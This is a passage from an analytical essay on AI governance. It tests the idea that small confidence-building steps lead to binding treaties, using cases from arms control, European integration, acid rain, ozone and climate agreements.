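The stakes would still have to rise in small steps. After accident notices, the two governments might give notice of their large training runs, then admit observers to a few data centres, and then try a short joint pause. Each step would prepare their officials and institutions for the next. The September arrangement contains only the first step. Going straight from there to a limit on training would be a large jump in stakes, and in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, most of the groups that had done well at low stakes failed when the stakes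 jumped.

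## The record in arms control and military confidence-building

Arms control offers more direct evidence than laboratory experiments do, because rival states have been exchanging scientists, data, notices and inspectors since the 1950s. Some of those exchanges came before important treaties, and people who recommend small steps usually cite those cases, which makes the record look better than it is.

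### Choosing the cases

VERTIC (2019), a research organisation that specialises in verification, explored the idea of an international group of scientific experts on nuclear disarmament. Its model was a group of seismologists that met from 1976 to 1996, before a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. *WP1595 Report* (2019), a conference report, concluded from the test-ban talks that technical work is worth pursuing even while politics is blocked. That may be right, but people copy the test-ban talks because they produced a treaty. The talks on biological weapons also had technical experts, but those talks collapsed, so nobody holds them up as a model.

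Testing whether technical cooperation leads to treaties requires counting the exchanges that stalled and the treaties that had no such preparation. Suppose rivals in 20 fields start exchanging technical data and later sign treaties in four of them. Someone who studied only those four would find cooperation before every treaty, even though only a fifth of the exchanges were followed by one. If rivals who exchanged nothing signed treaties just as often, the cooperation made no difference. The Biological Weapons Convention is an example of a treaty without such preparation, since states signed it in 1972, after Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, without first building a system of shared reports or inspections.

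Even a full count of cases would probably overstate how much small steps help, because governments are more willing to start technical talks where they already think they might agree. Treaties are also unlikely to begin with. Perry World House cites an article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman titled *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

The ten cases below are not a random sample, but they include failures as well as successes.

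| First step | What followed | Years between | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' conference on detecting nuclear tests, 1958 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 5 | Fear of fallout, Cuban missile crisis |
| Seismologists' group, 1976 | Comprehensive test ban, 1996, not in force | 20 | End of the Cold War |
| Joint measurement of nuclear tests, 1988 | Ratification in 1990 of a limit signed in 1974 | 2 | Gorbachev's change of policy |
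| Notice of military exercises in Europe, 1975 | Treaty limiting conventional forces, 1990 | 15 | Gorbachev's change of policy |
| Declarations on biological research, 1986 | Collapse of a verification protocol, 2001 | 15 | New US administration, company secrets |
| UN expert talks on cyberspace, 2004 | Voluntary norms, no treaty on state conduct | 22 so far | Disagreement over what a treaty is for |
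| Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 | Mandate to develop an instrument by 2028 | 12 so far | Opposition from arms producers |
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | 24 | Gorbachev's change of policy |
| US-Soviet rules for ships and aircraft at sea, 1972 | No limit on surface fleets | None | US Navy opposition to limits |
| US-China defence telephone line, 2008 | Refused calls and suspended contacts, new crisis talks in 2026 | 18 | Disputes over Taiwan |

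The first four cases ended in a limit on weapons or tests, but in each, a crisis or a political change in Moscow could also explain the result. These causes cannot be separated from the effect of the small steps using the table alone, but the details of the cases help to distinguish them.

### Nuclear testing from 1958 to 1963

A decade after the Baruch plan failed, Washington and Moscow still disagreed about whether controls or a ban on nuclear weapons should come first. The historian Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts that both sides then looked for a small, manageable first step and in 1957 proposed a ban on testing. Khrushchev thought technical talks were a way of delaying the ban, but Eisenhower would not hold political talks until scientists had agreed on how to detect a violation. Khrushchev eventually agreed to hold the technical talks first,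 and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

Underground tests were the hardest problem. An explosion deep enough to contain its radioactive debris can be detected only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of a small earthquake. The experts had data from just one such test. They nevertheless agreed on a network based on a British proposal for 160 to 170 land stations, and expected it to identify 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

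*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that what to do about the remaining events was left open. The West wanted an on-site inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. After a last rush of tests, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years. This is among the best evidence for the optimists in the history of arms control. Public alarm about fallout had also been pushing the three governments toward a halt, and Moscow had announced a conditional one in March, before the experts met. But the conference gave Eisenhower the agreed technical basis he had asked for.

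Data from American tests in October 1958 soon undermined that basis, suggesting that the network could reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons upwards. Scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that a state could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 if it set off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a ban would spend its time inventing ways to evade one.

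When the scientists met again in late 1959, they split by nationality over the same data. For an underground explosion of Y kilotons, they estimated the seismic magnitude M as follows:

American estimate: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet estimate: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas nearly agree for a 20-kiloton explosion (4.95 and 5.07) but differ more for a 1-kiloton explosion (3.65 and 4.2). The difference mattered because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. If instruments had correctly identified 95 per cent of them, the Americans would have expected 1,250 unexplained events a year and the Soviets 150.

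Barth finds no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and he thinks the Americans were genuinely concerned about the limits of detection. Hans Bethe, an American physicist, presented the case for the cavity theory even though he strongly favoured a test ban. The episode suggests that sharing AI incident data may not give rival governments the same picture of the risk, because honest experts can read sparse data in the way that suits their own side.

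The diplomats meanwhile bargained over how many inspections and seismic stations to allow. Washington first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later came down to between 8 and 10, while Moscow offered two or three. Washington also wanted at least seven automatic seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow would accept only three. The estimates behind Washington's demands turned out to be far too high. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

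The pause in testing ended on 31 August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. It began its largest series of tests the next day, and Richards and Zavales say it had obviously been preparing for some time. The US government, by contrast, had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium. Almost three years of Soviet restraint had therefore given the Americans little indication of what Moscow would do next. The Soviet Union may not have planned from the start to resume, however, since a crisis over Berlin had also broken out by then.

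After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides became more willing to compromise. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in Moscow, after ten days of talks, on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not ban underground tests. It contained no verification system because each state could watch for the banned tests from outside the others' territory. The experts of 1958 had helped by showing which tests were easy to detect, but most of their work had been on underground tests.

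The partial ban is also one of the strongest historical examples for those who fear that small agreements displace larger ones. It dealt with the fallout that frightened the public but let weapons development continue. Over the next three decades states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground testing programme a condition of their support for the treaty. But in 1963, at least, a comprehensive ban was probably not achievable. Kennedy's negotiators had tried for one first, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved it even if the two sides had agreed on inspections.

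### From the partial ban to the comprehensive ban

By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the network the experts had designed. Yet no comprehensive ban followed for almost thirty years. If poor verification had been the main obstacle, better monitoring should have made more difference.

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1991) records the group's thirty-second session, under the Swedish seismologist Ola Dahlman. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) says Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for its entire twenty years. The group met regularly, kept experienced people, and developed common methods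 before governments had agreed on a limit, which is what optimists want AI testing institutes to do.

The group also ran trials, starting in 1984, when participating countries exchanged basic measurements such as the arrival times of seismic waves. A second trial, in 1991, tested the exchange of full recordings. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes the plans for a third, which would test a global monitoring system under realistic operating conditions. This trial began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating a comprehensive test ban, and they based the treaty's monitoring system largely on the group's work. That system has 170 seismic stations, the same number as in a 1960 design.

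The Joint Verification Experiment involved only the United States and the Soviet Union and had a narrower purpose. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, specialists from their weapons laboratories met to help the diplomats and decided to settle the matter by experiment, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts. In August 1988 Soviet scientists helped measure an explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans did the same at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

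The results helped the two governments agree in 1990 on verification protocols for the 1974 treaty and a related treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with the ratification of the 1974 treaty that December. This is a clear case of a technical step leading to a binding agreement within two years. But diplomats had chosen the limit fourteen years before the experiment, and both governments had said since 1976 that they would observe it. The experiment therefore added legal force and better checks to a limit that already guided their conduct.

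Not everyone involved saw it as a step towards a complete ban. In a statement on the day of the Nevada explosion, Ronald Reagan said that the United States must continue to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988).

The experiment did create lasting friendships. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together for more than twenty years, and in 2013 their governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary. On the 30th, both governments were silent, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30th Anniversary of JVE*. Relations between them had deteriorated, and the scientists could do little more than exchange letters hoping that cooperation would resume.

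Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Moscow and Washington had both stopped testing. In 1995, while other states were deciding whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, the nuclear powers promised to finish the test ban treaty by 1996. India blocked the text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote that September. By then the leading nuclear powers had decades of test data and increasingly good computer simulations, so a complete ban restricted them much less than it would have in 1963.

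Thirty years later the test ban treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states and lacks nine of them, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The nine include the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, fewer than a dozen of the more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 took place in the past three decades. Some of that restraint began before the treaty, and it may not last, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

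The seismologists' work made the treaty easier to write and monitor. This history fits well with Baker's modest claim that voluntary work on AI can shape a later agreement. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that such work creates the demand for a limit, because the group met for eighteen years before treaty negotiations began, and it took the end of the Cold War to start them.

### Armies in Europe

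In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, so that no one would mistake an exercise for an invasion. The commitment had no legal force, and inviting observers was optional.

States made little progress for the next ten years. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, they agreed on much stronger rules. They had to give 42 days' notice of activities involving at least 13,000 troops and invite observers to the larger ones, and they could not refuse inspections. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Three years later, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe and set similar ceilings for artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft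 and attack helicopters. States destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment to comply.

Governments began with voluntary notices, added inspections, and ended with a binding treaty that made them give up weapons. Optimists hope AI cooperation will follow the same sequence. The Stockholm agreement gave both armies practice in receiving inspectors, which may help explain why negotiators needed only twenty months to finish the 1990 treaty.

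Gorbachev's leadership is the main rival explanation. The Soviet Union had long treated inspection on its territory as a cover for spying, but in August 1986 the chief of the Soviet general staff came to Stockholm to accept inspections in person. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

A second set of negotiations helps separate the two explanations. From 1973 to early 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact held talks in Vienna aimed directly at cutting troops in central Europe, but they reached no agreement. The gradual and direct approaches both made little progress before Gorbachev, and Europe moved quickly once he had changed Soviet policy. That change therefore looks like the necessary cause. The earlier steps probably affected how fast governments could use the opportunity and what kind of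 inspections they put in the treaty.

The agreements did not survive when hostility returned, and the binding treaty was no more durable than the voluntary measures. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Lonergan notes in War on the Rocks that, also in 2023, Russia stopped sharing the data on its forces required by the Vienna Document, the voluntary successor to Helsinki and Stockholm.

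### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but gives no one the power to check compliance. In 1986 its members tried to make up for this by agreeing that each state would voluntarily report every year on its high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes to the reports.

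For decades, fewer than half of the members sent in a declaration in a typical year. Declarations could also be misleading. The Soviet Union took part from the first round, in 1987, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments much of their information about the programme, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. An insincere government would behave this way under the two-round model.

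The members nevertheless moved toward stronger commitments. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures from a scientific point of view, and in 1995 they began to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2001 they had a draft with mandatory declarations and visits to laboratories. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk, and the negotiations collapsed. In 2022 the members set up a working group that took up verification again.

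Optimists can reasonably blame this failure on the new administration of George W. Bush, which was hostile to several arms agreements, rather than on the small steps. But if a change of government can undo fifteen years of gradual work, small steps offer little protection against political change. Optimists who blame Bush for this failure also have to account for Gorbachev's role in the European success.

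### Cyberspace and autonomous weapons

Russia first raised information security at the UN in 1998, and a group of government experts began work in 2004 but failed to agree on a report. In 2013 a later group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 another group, including Russia's expert, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. A few months later, in December, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

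In 2024 the UN opened a directory of officials whom states can contact about a serious cyber incident, and in 2025 its members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber issues. After more than twenty years of talks, there is still no treaty on how states may behave in cyberspace.

Secrecy is one reason states have no binding treaty on their own conduct in cyberspace. Governments value their ability to spy and attack online and cannot easily check what others are doing. Another reason is a disagreement that two decades of discussion have not resolved. Russia and China have favoured a treaty, but the United States and its allies fear that it would help governments to control information and would be hard to enforce. States found it easier to accept duties about other people's conduct than about their own. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a binding convention on cybercrime, which was negotiated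 separately and mainly covers criminals and electronic evidence.

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human approval, resemble advanced AI even more closely. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have been discussing them since 2014 and make decisions by consensus. At their review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate to negotiate, and the experts continued their talks without a concrete goal, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The Red Cross took some comfort from a deeper shared understanding of the risks and was confident that states would find a path to a binding instrument the next year (ICRC, 2021).

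They had not found one by the next review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

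The result was a two-year mandate to work on an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on a softer one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

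The talks have made some progress. The experts, who had no set goal in 2021, now have a task and a deadline, and their technical work has given diplomats a text to start from. But the question that divided them at the previous conference, whether the rules should be binding, is still open. The poor state of diplomacy overall may be partly to blame. Perry World House notes that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on a final document, even after its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

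Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons increasingly want to leave the consensus process, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties show that supporters of a ban can write binding rules without waiting for every government. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Diplomats quoted by Anews in 2021 warned that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use without the countries that make them.

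### Hotlines and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the partial test ban. The line cannot have done much to bring about the treaty in so short a time. The missile crisis motivated both agreements, so their order alone does not show that the first led to the second.

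The hotline was useful in its own right. According to War on the Rocks, Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misreading American actions. It was less useful when the problem was a hostile act rather than a misunderstanding. On 31 October 2016, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election, but much of the interference had already taken place.

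The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with the danger of American and Soviet warships harassing each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and it banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming their guns at the other side. The two navies also met every year to review recent incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

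The agreement was binding and changed how captains behaved, but it did not lead to a limit on the size of either surface fleet, which the US Navy firmly opposed. It helped prevent accidents for decades but did not change the contest between the navies, so it is a good model for those who value confidence-building measures for their own sake. It also had advantages that an AI channel lacks, since the crews on both sides worked for the governments that had signed, and each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

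Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987. That December they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and they sent the notices it required through the new centres, as they did for later arms treaties. This shows that governments can reuse a channel for harder tasks, but not that the channel led to the treaty, because negotiators had been working on the missiles since 1981 and had nearly finished when the centres were agreed. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START, which limited nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to give warning of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement that set no limits.

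China has treated its military lines with the United States differently. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call and Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

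Beijing also cuts contacts in protest. In August 2022 it suspended military communication with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contact remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Chinese officials have long suspected that reliable safety arrangements would make it easier for American forces to operate close to China's coast. After the Cuban crisis, Moscow saw a working line as protection against war, whereas Beijing has withheld contact to show displeasure and perhaps to make the other side more careful.

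There are some signs of change. On 2 and 3 November 2026, a new working group on crisis communication held its first meeting in Washington, and the two governments have said they will speed up work on a memorandum. Neither the memorandum nor the AI incident channel would be much use in a dispute over Taiwan if Beijing again refused to answer.

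## The record in European integration, pollution, nuclear safety and health

The best precedents for the optimists are civilian agreements. The six countries that pooled their coal and steel industries in 1951 went on to found what is now the European Union. A convention on the ozone layer set no limits, but within two and a half years it led to a treaty that has since ended almost all use of the chemicals it first covered. Governments also signed a climate convention that followed the same plan, but more than thirty years later they still choose their own targets.

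### Coal, steel and the common market

Haas built his theory of spillover on the European Coal and Steel Community, but that community began with a binding and fairly deep treaty, a much larger step than an incident channel. Armies depended on coal and steel, and France wanted some control over both before West Germany recovered its strength. In April 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to set up a High Authority that could tax coal and steel firms, fine them, and limit their output in a crisis. They also created a court to settle disputes.

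Britain would not accept such an authority, and six willing countries went ahead without it. Britain joined in 1973, after de Gaulle had vetoed its applications in 1963 and 1967. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, asks how long France and Germany would have had to wait if they had settled for a weak agreement that Britain found harmless and then tried to persuade Britain to accept a stronger one.

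The six next tried to create a common army. The Korean War had begun in 1950, the United States wanted German troops to help defend Western Europe, and France preferred to have them under European command. All six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. By the time it came before the French National Assembly in August 1954, Stalin was dead, the fighting in Korea had stopped, and the need seemed less pressing. The Assembly rejected the treaty by 319 votes to 264, and West Germany joined NATO the following year. Two years of running coal and steel together had not persuaded enough French deputies to share control of the army, which is consistent with Hoffmann's argument about high politics.

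Governments then returned to economic integration. Monnet wanted to add one more sector, atomic energy. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, thought going sector by sector would take too long and proposed a common market for all goods. The six agreed to both in the Rome treaties of March 1957. The atomic energy community stayed marginal, partly because France wanted to run its own nuclear programme, while the common market became the core of European integration.

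The European Coal and Steel Community had supplied experienced staff, including Pierre Uri, who wrote much of the report on which the negotiators relied. But the bold step worked better than the cautious one, and historians such as Alan Milward attribute it mainly to national economic interests. German manufacturers and French farmers both wanted customers abroad.

In March 1965 the European Commission, the new Community's executive, tried the sort of brokering that Haas had described by tying money for farming, which France wanted, to an independent income for the Community and more power for the European Parliament, which de Gaulle did not want. He also disliked the treaty's plan for more majority voting from January 1966. French ministers stayed away for about seven months. They returned after a compromise that, in practice, let a government hold up a vote by claiming that its very important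 interests were at stake. De Gaulle had blocked new powers for the Community but had not undone what France had already promised, and the six completed their customs union in July 1968, eighteen months early.

After the crisis, Haas conceded in the late 1960s that he had underrated nationalism and leaders like de Gaulle. He also thought that support based on practical interests could be short-lived, because people lose interest in an institution once it stops benefiting them. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975) he went further and called the theory more outdated than wrong. The theory had assumed that governments would gradually hand their tasks to a regional authority of a fairly predictable kind. By the 1970s, governments faced problems such as energy supply that reached well beyond Europe, and they handled these through overlapping arrangements whose aims kept changing.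 Haas concluded that the study of regional integration should become part of a wider study of how countries depend on one another.

Integration sped up again in the 1980s, which revived interest in his theory. Downs points out that when the members deepened their cooperation in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they also gave the European Court of Justice more power to monitor and punish breaches. National judges also apply European law, so a company can often hold its government to a promise in domestic courts.

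### Acid rain

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is a better match for what governments are now doing on AI. States from both sides of the Cold War agreed to reduce pollution as far as possible, but set no numerical targets. The convention's most useful part was a shared monitoring programme, EMEP, which had started two years earlier. Stations across Europe measured sulphur in the air and rain. Modellers combined the readings with weather data and each country's emissions to estimate how much of the sulphur falling on one country came from each of the others.

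The results made it hard to deny that sulphur crossed borders. They also provided a rough check on national figures, because a government that claimed a large cut would have had to explain why its neighbours' rain was as acid as before.

In 1985 a group of states signed a protocol that required each to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 level by 1993. West Germany resisted binding cuts until 1982, when it became alarmed about damage to its own forests and began to support them. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. Many of the signatories had already planned cuts of roughly that size, or expected them anyway because they were replacing coal with nuclear power. Together the parties more than halved their emissions by 1993, but the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe explains part of the fall.

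A second sulphur protocol, in 1994, depended much more on the shared science. Researchers had mapped how much acid the soils and lakes in each part of Europe could absorb without lasting damage. Negotiators used a computer model, developed at an institute in Austria, to work out which countries' cuts would protect the most land for the least money. Each country received its own emissions ceiling, and this time Britain signed. Negotiators could not have written these ceilings without the maps and the model. The protocol is therefore the best example of the optimists' claim that common methods prepare the way for a treaty. However, the method took fifteen years to mature, and by 1994 much of Europe had already found cheaper ways to burn less sulphur.

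### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange data. They had failed to agree on controls because the United States and the European Community each favoured rules that suited its own industry, but they resolved to keep negotiating and to aim for a protocol by 1987.

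Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later denied that the hole had driven the talks, since nobody had yet proved what caused it. He may be right about the negotiators, but the public had heard about the hole.

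The protocol also changed what a country could gain by staying out. This matters in environmental treaties, Downs explains, because everyone benefits from a healthier ozone layer, including a country that goes on making CFCs. The others therefore have to threaten it with the loss of something else, such as trade. The protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A non-member that exported refrigerators would lose more of its market each time another country joined.

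Members can add a new chemical to the protocol through an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They can speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which needs no ratification. They must first try to reach consensus on the adjustment. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that opposed it.

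Members used the procedure in 1990 to replace the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and again in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Neither change had to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify it. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for their new equipment. Every UN member eventually joined.

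Downs thinks falling costs explain much of this success. In his account, American producers responded to the growing evidence against CFCs by developing substitutes, which gave large firms such as DuPont a strong reason to lobby for a treaty that would remove the old product. But DuPont had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when it expected little regulation, and resumed it in 1986, while governments were discussing controls. The prospect of controls probably helped to lower the cost of complying with them.

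Cheating has been detected, but only after a delay. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although every country should have stopped making it by 2010. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Detecting the illegal production did not require inspectors to enter the country, but it took about five years.

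### Climate

Like the Vienna Convention, the UN climate convention of 1992 set out general duties and annual meetings and left limits to later protocols. Industrialised countries accepted a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which most of the major ones missed.

The talks on binding limits took much longer than those on ozone. Downie (2020), in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, describes a Kyoto phase that began with the convention's first conference in 1995 and lasted a decade. Downie also separates the American government into agencies with their own positions, including the environment, energy and treasury departments. Contact may therefore fail to change what a state wants, because talks may convince only the officials who attend them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions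 without also limiting those of developing countries.

That December, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol anyway. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012, and set no limits for China or India. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, and promised a cut of 6 per cent, but its emissions rose well above their 1990 level. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 per cent added. Canada withdrew before this penalty could apply. Downs and colleagues had warned that deep commitments need strong enforcement, and Kyoto's enforcement failed because a country could avoid the penalty by leaving.

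Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own targets. They must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to reach it. Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, called Paris the first successful major climate meeting in 18 years. It succeeded in getting nearly every country to take part by requiring less of them. But the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. Solar power has become about 90 per cent cheaper since 2010, which has probably done more than the annual meetings to change what governments are willing to promise.

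The ozone and climate conventions started in the same way but led to very different results. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes, whereas the whole economy depended on fossil fuels. As with CFCs, only a few companies build the leading AI models, but the governments concerned expect AI to be worth far more to them than CFCs were.

### A test of the gradual model

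Some scholars of environmental law turned the gradual approach into a theory of how to design agreements. Downs calls it the transformational model. It assumes that states which deliberate together and receive new information will gradually come to want more cooperation. Its advocates recommend four rules:

- Let almost every country join.
- Start with soft commitments and few targets or deadlines.
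- Make decisions by near-unanimity.
- Deal with breaches through negotiation and help, without coercion.

The rules are meant to keep reluctant states participating long enough for their preferences to change. Some advocates would avoid the word "non-compliance" because it might turn a conversation into a dispute.

Downs tested the model with several colleagues. He reported early results in 1998 and published a full treatment, *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in 2000. The researchers began with 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Of these, 35 had no enforcement stronger than non-binding arbitration, five used language too vague to classify, and only ten specified a sanction, a fine or enforcement through domestic law.

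They used published accounts to measure an agreement's depth, defined as how much its members had changed their behaviour since signing it. Deeper agreements usually had stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The direct test compared fourteen agreements that had followed all four rules from the start with seven that had taken the opposite route, which Downs calls sequential. In those seven, a few willing states had first accepted stricter terms with much stronger enforcement, and others had joined later.

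| | Transformational | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreements** | 14 | 7 |
| **First members** | Nearly everyone | A willing few |
| **First commitments** | Soft | Stricter, with enforcement |
| **Depth reached** | Nearly a third achieved nothing | Median 53% deeper |
| **Growth in membership** | Began near its maximum | 308% on average |

The sequential agreements were still deeper after the researchers adjusted for their smaller size. They also grew quickly. At the average rate, an agreement that began with five members would have ended with about twenty, so strict terms had not kept most countries out permanently.

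Downs accepts that states change their minds, but argues that changes in prices and technology cause this more often than discussion does. For example, governments in north-western Europe banned oil-based drilling fluids at new wells after companies had developed water-based ones. He also doubts that joining an agreement gives a country much information it could not get from the press or campaign groups. He adds that talks can fail, as they had between the two Koreas and over Cyprus.

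The study, however, assumes that without the agreement, states would have gone on as they were when they signed, so it credits a sulphur treaty with every coal-fired factory that later closed for other reasons. States that already want a deep agreement may also be the ones most willing to accept enforcement, in which case the enforcement did not cause the depth. Twenty-one agreements are too few to settle the matter, and Downs describes the depth scale as crude.

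Later work is more favourable to environmental agreements in general, but it does not support the transformational model. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, reports substantial disagreement about how well these agreements solve the problems they address. But Young and his co-authors compared the results of two large research projects and concluded that the agreements clearly make a difference. The influences they examined included the distribution of power, the rules for making decisions, and how well people understood the problem.

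Goodman and Jinks (2004) argue in *How to Influence States* that governments sometimes adopt the practices of the states around them without necessarily being convinced or coerced, a process they call acculturation. This is a reason to include reluctant states early. Their subject is human rights, however, and the argument may apply less well to AI, because a government might gain an advantage over others by secretly training a more powerful model, while it gains none by torturing prisoners.

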